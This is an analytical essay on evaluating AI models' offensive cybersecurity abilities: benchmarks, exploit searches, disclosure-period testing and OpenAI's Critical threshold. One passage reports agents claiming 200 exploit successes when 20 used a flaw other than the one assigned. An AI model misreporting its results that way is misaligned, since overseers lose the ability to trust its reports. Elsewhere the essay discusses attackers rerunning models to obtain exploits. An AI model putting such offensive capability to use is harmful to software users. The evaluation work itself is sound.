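*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a fixed set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. In each challenge, a model has to reach a security objective, such as running its own code on the target, but nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route. Some challenges may require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one.

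| Test | Model | Reported successes | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 crashes at the highest level | about 7,000 runs |
| Open-source projects | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 crashes at the highest level | about 7,000 runs |
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | several dozen finds | about 1,000 runs |
| Linux kernel | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 flaws with exploits | 2,308 candidates |
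| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 challenges | 226 challenges |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 challenges | 226 challenges |

The last column mixes rates per run, per candidate and per challenge, so models can be compared only within the same test, as with the two on FrontierCyber.

Automatic checking works well for some kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them. Anthropic sent 112 reports by Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them described real flaws. Rating a flaw's severity takes more judgement. Security experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

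A working exploit also does not prove that the model solved the item it was given. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux search, the agents claimed 200 successes, but Help Net Security reports that 20 relied on a different unknown flaw from the assigned one. A test that checked only whether an exploit worked would have credited the agents with the wrong flaws in those 20 cases. OpenAI added a separate check of which flaw each exploit used.

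### Commitments to secret finds

Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the maintainers privately and publish the details later, so that attackers cannot use the flaw before it is fixed. Until the details are out, readers have to take the researchers' claim on trust. When Carlini and colleagues published their post, over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unfixed, so they could describe very few of them.

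They therefore published 15 cryptographic commitments, which are hashes that fix a document's contents without revealing them, and promised to release each document once disclosure was complete. Until then, they point out, readers cannot rule out that the files are empty. In its September announcement, OpenAI gave no such commitments for the two unknown flaws from its benchmark.

Anthropic has since extended the practice with a public dashboard, which listed 7,349 commitments on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Readers see only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. They can then also see the severity ratings and the date of discovery, and when the disclosure period ends, the name of the project and the type of flaw. Withdrawn commitments are marked but stay on the list, so Anthropic cannot quietly drop claims that turn out to be wrong.

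The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first appeared on the list. A sceptical reader can rely only on a dated copy of the list saved by someone outside the company. The commitments also don't show how many runs Anthropic needed, so readers can't use them to estimate a success rate.

### The disclosure period as a time for testing

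Carlini and colleagues allow at most 90 days, plus a possible 45, between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. During this time, the finder can give other models the same version of the program and see whether they find the flaw. The models can have web access as long as no fix or discussion of the flaw has appeared online. Security research already has this delay, whereas someone who solves a mathematics problem would have to postpone publication just to allow such tests.

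For a flaw reported on 7 April 2026, the day of Anthropic's announcement, the longest period would have ended on 20 August. OpenAI had an internal version of Astra by then, but did not begin releasing it until 3 September. Within that period, Anthropic could have tested models available in spring and summer on the flaw, but not the released Astra. It could still test Astra later, with web access turned off, because the model's knowledge cutoff came before the flaw was published.

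The period is often much shorter. Help Net Security reported that ten days after OpenAI's Linux search began, 61 of the 948 flaws had repairs in the main version of the kernel, 43 had repairs waiting for inclusion, and 299 were being reported and discussed publicly. If these groups do not overlap, 43% of the flaws were no longer fully secret. Repairs to open-source software are public, so a model that can search the web may work out a flaw from its repair before anyone publishes a description.

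Other flaws stay secret much longer because people cannot review and repair them as fast as models find them. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some of them without outside review, and knew of repairs for 629. These flaws therefore provide far more possible test items than any benchmark of open problems. But it would be wrong for Anthropic to delay a report to preserve a test item, because users would stay exposed for longer, so testing has to fit into the time that review and repair already take.

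Testing another company's model adds a risk, since a success leaves a description of an unrepaired flaw on that company's servers.

Two developers can also find the same flaw. According to it-daily's *Tracking down security vulnerabilities*, OpenAI found one in the network program dnsmasq, publicly identified as CVE-2026-4890. Anthropic's dashboard lists the same identifier. If both models found the flaw while it was secret, that is good evidence that neither success was a fluke. But the shared identifier alone does not show who found the flaw first or what the other developer already knew.

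### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model with suitable tools reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at "all severity levels" and across "many" hardened critical systems in real use, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

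On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Without waiting to be sure, it tightened security, extended monitoring and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. Besides the perfect ExploitBench score and the test on 20 recent flaws, it cited expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks on both. OpenAI did not report how many attempts these tests took, how many failed, or how many systems Astra had tried to attack. It also did not say how much the experts had guided the model, although one of the two routes to Critical requires success without human intervention.

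One browser and one operating system are also few examples for a threshold that refers to "many" systems. Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, concluded that the capabilities it saw were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. In Irregular's own browser test, an important layer of protection was switched off. Irregular's conclusion doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since the two used different targets and perhaps different amounts of effort. But it makes the number of hardened systems in OpenAI's tests more important, and OpenAI did not give that number.

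Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" from automated tests, expert work and other evidence, and OpenAI did not claim that any single result was decisive. The group can therefore give more weight to a convincing demonstration than to a benchmark that may be contaminated. But outsiders would find the decision hard to reproduce, because OpenAI specifies no number of systems, success rate or cost at which a model becomes Critical.

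The October search of Linux is much stronger evidence that such finds can be frequent. It used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates Critical. However, all 948 flaws were in one kernel, so the search is better evidence of how often the model succeeds than of how many different systems it can break into.

### "Can" and "reliably"

The Critical threshold is about what a model *can* do, and one unaided success is enough to establish an ability in this sense if the testers have verified it. But the threshold's terms "many" and "all severity levels" require a range of successes.

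OpenAI's plainer explanations make this requirement easier to overlook. On 1 September, the company described the threshold as being able to find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. Its *Safety overview* (2026) gave nearly the same explanation at launch. Both versions leave out the severity levels and replace "critical systems" with well-protected ones. In an earlier post, OpenAI had said that even the lower level, High, includes models that can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The number of systems and the lack of human help therefore have to account for much of the difference between the two levels.

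The formal definition of High comes closer to requiring reliability. It covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A tool that worked once in a million attempts would hardly remove a bottleneck. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls this threshold "pretty vague" and says Critical "sounds extremely high".

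OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the Critical wording for its highest cyber tier. That wording does not include the word "reliably" for zero-day exploits, although one criterion in the framework's tiers for loss of control over a model is the ability to "reliably evade detection".

Anthropic instead limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers because of the model's security skills, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. This let Anthropic respond to the evidence as a whole without having to decide whether the model had met a written threshold. But outsiders have no stated rule they can use to predict how Anthropic will treat the next model, or to object if it treats a similar one less strictly.

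### When one success is enough

A low success rate may be a weak reason to relax precautions, because an attacker can run a model many times on a copy of a program, discard the failures and keep the one exploit that works. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a serious flaw. A thousand runs would then have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and three thousand would have a 95% chance. Anthropic's OpenBSD runs cost at most about $20 each on average. At that price, three thousand runs would cost $60,000, which a criminal group or a government could afford.

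Failed tests also provide limited reassurance. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better tools or more attempts might reveal more. It adds in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under such a rule, one verified success should trigger protection immediately, because it shows that the model can do the task. Waiting for a precise success rate could allow serious harm that delaying the model's release by a few weeks would have prevented.

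The success rate matters more for other decisions. An attack on a live network may alert defenders when it fails, so an attacker cannot repeat it as freely as a search on a private copy. Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI expects Astra's to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. To decide how long such restrictions should last, or whether a new model needs stricter ones, a company has to know how often the model succeeds and on what targets, which it cannot learn from one success.

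A vulnerability that has already been used as a test item is also a poor guide to what the next model can do. That model's training data may include it, so finding it again would not show that the new model is more dangerous. The Critical label can't show this either, because it is the highest level and both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber already have it.

OpenAI was therefore right to take precautions in August, before it had settled the classification. Its September evidence supports the claim that Astra could attack some hardened systems, but the evidence for "many" is incomplete without the number of targets and attempts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework. A new version could set separate evidence thresholds for taking precautions and for settling a classification, and require published attempt counts for the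 latter.

### Simulated networks

Testers can compare successive models more easily on a simulated network, a group of computers set up only for the test. Its builders know at least one route through it, so a model's failure cannot mean the task was impossible. They can reset the network after every attempt and give each new model the same number of tries. No outside users depend on these computers, so the builders face no disclosure deadline that would require them to publish the solution.

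The UK's AI Security Institute built one such simulation, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. Ten attempts are therefore too few for a firm ranking, but the testers can run more. They could not run more attempts on a newly found flaw once its fix was public, unless both models had training cutoffs before then and no web access.

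Irregular also uses repeatable scenarios that require a model to plan a whole attack and recover from setbacks. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's shorter network simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and Astra reached 100%, so these simulations have become too easy even though their solutions are private.

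Repeated use also weakens the secrecy, because developers could train on transcripts of successful attempts. The builders can change details between tests, such as the network layout, but then have to check that the new version is equally difficult. Exploiting flaws that the builders chose also doesn't show that a model can discover unknown ones in real software.

FrontierCyber combines some advantages of both kinds of test. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the same objectives on the same real systems, and Astra found several unknown flaws that Sol, the older model, had missed. After the maintainers repair those flaws, testers can set the same objective again on the new version, which is not possible with a solved problem in mathematics. But the repaired system may be harder to attack, so testers would also need to run an older model on it to see how much of a change in the scores comes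 from the software.

Irregular's difficulty ratings cannot replace that comparison, because both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated Easy, 15% of those rated Medium and 17% of those rated Hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the challenges rated Elite, the highest rating, which leaves room to detect an improvement in a later model.
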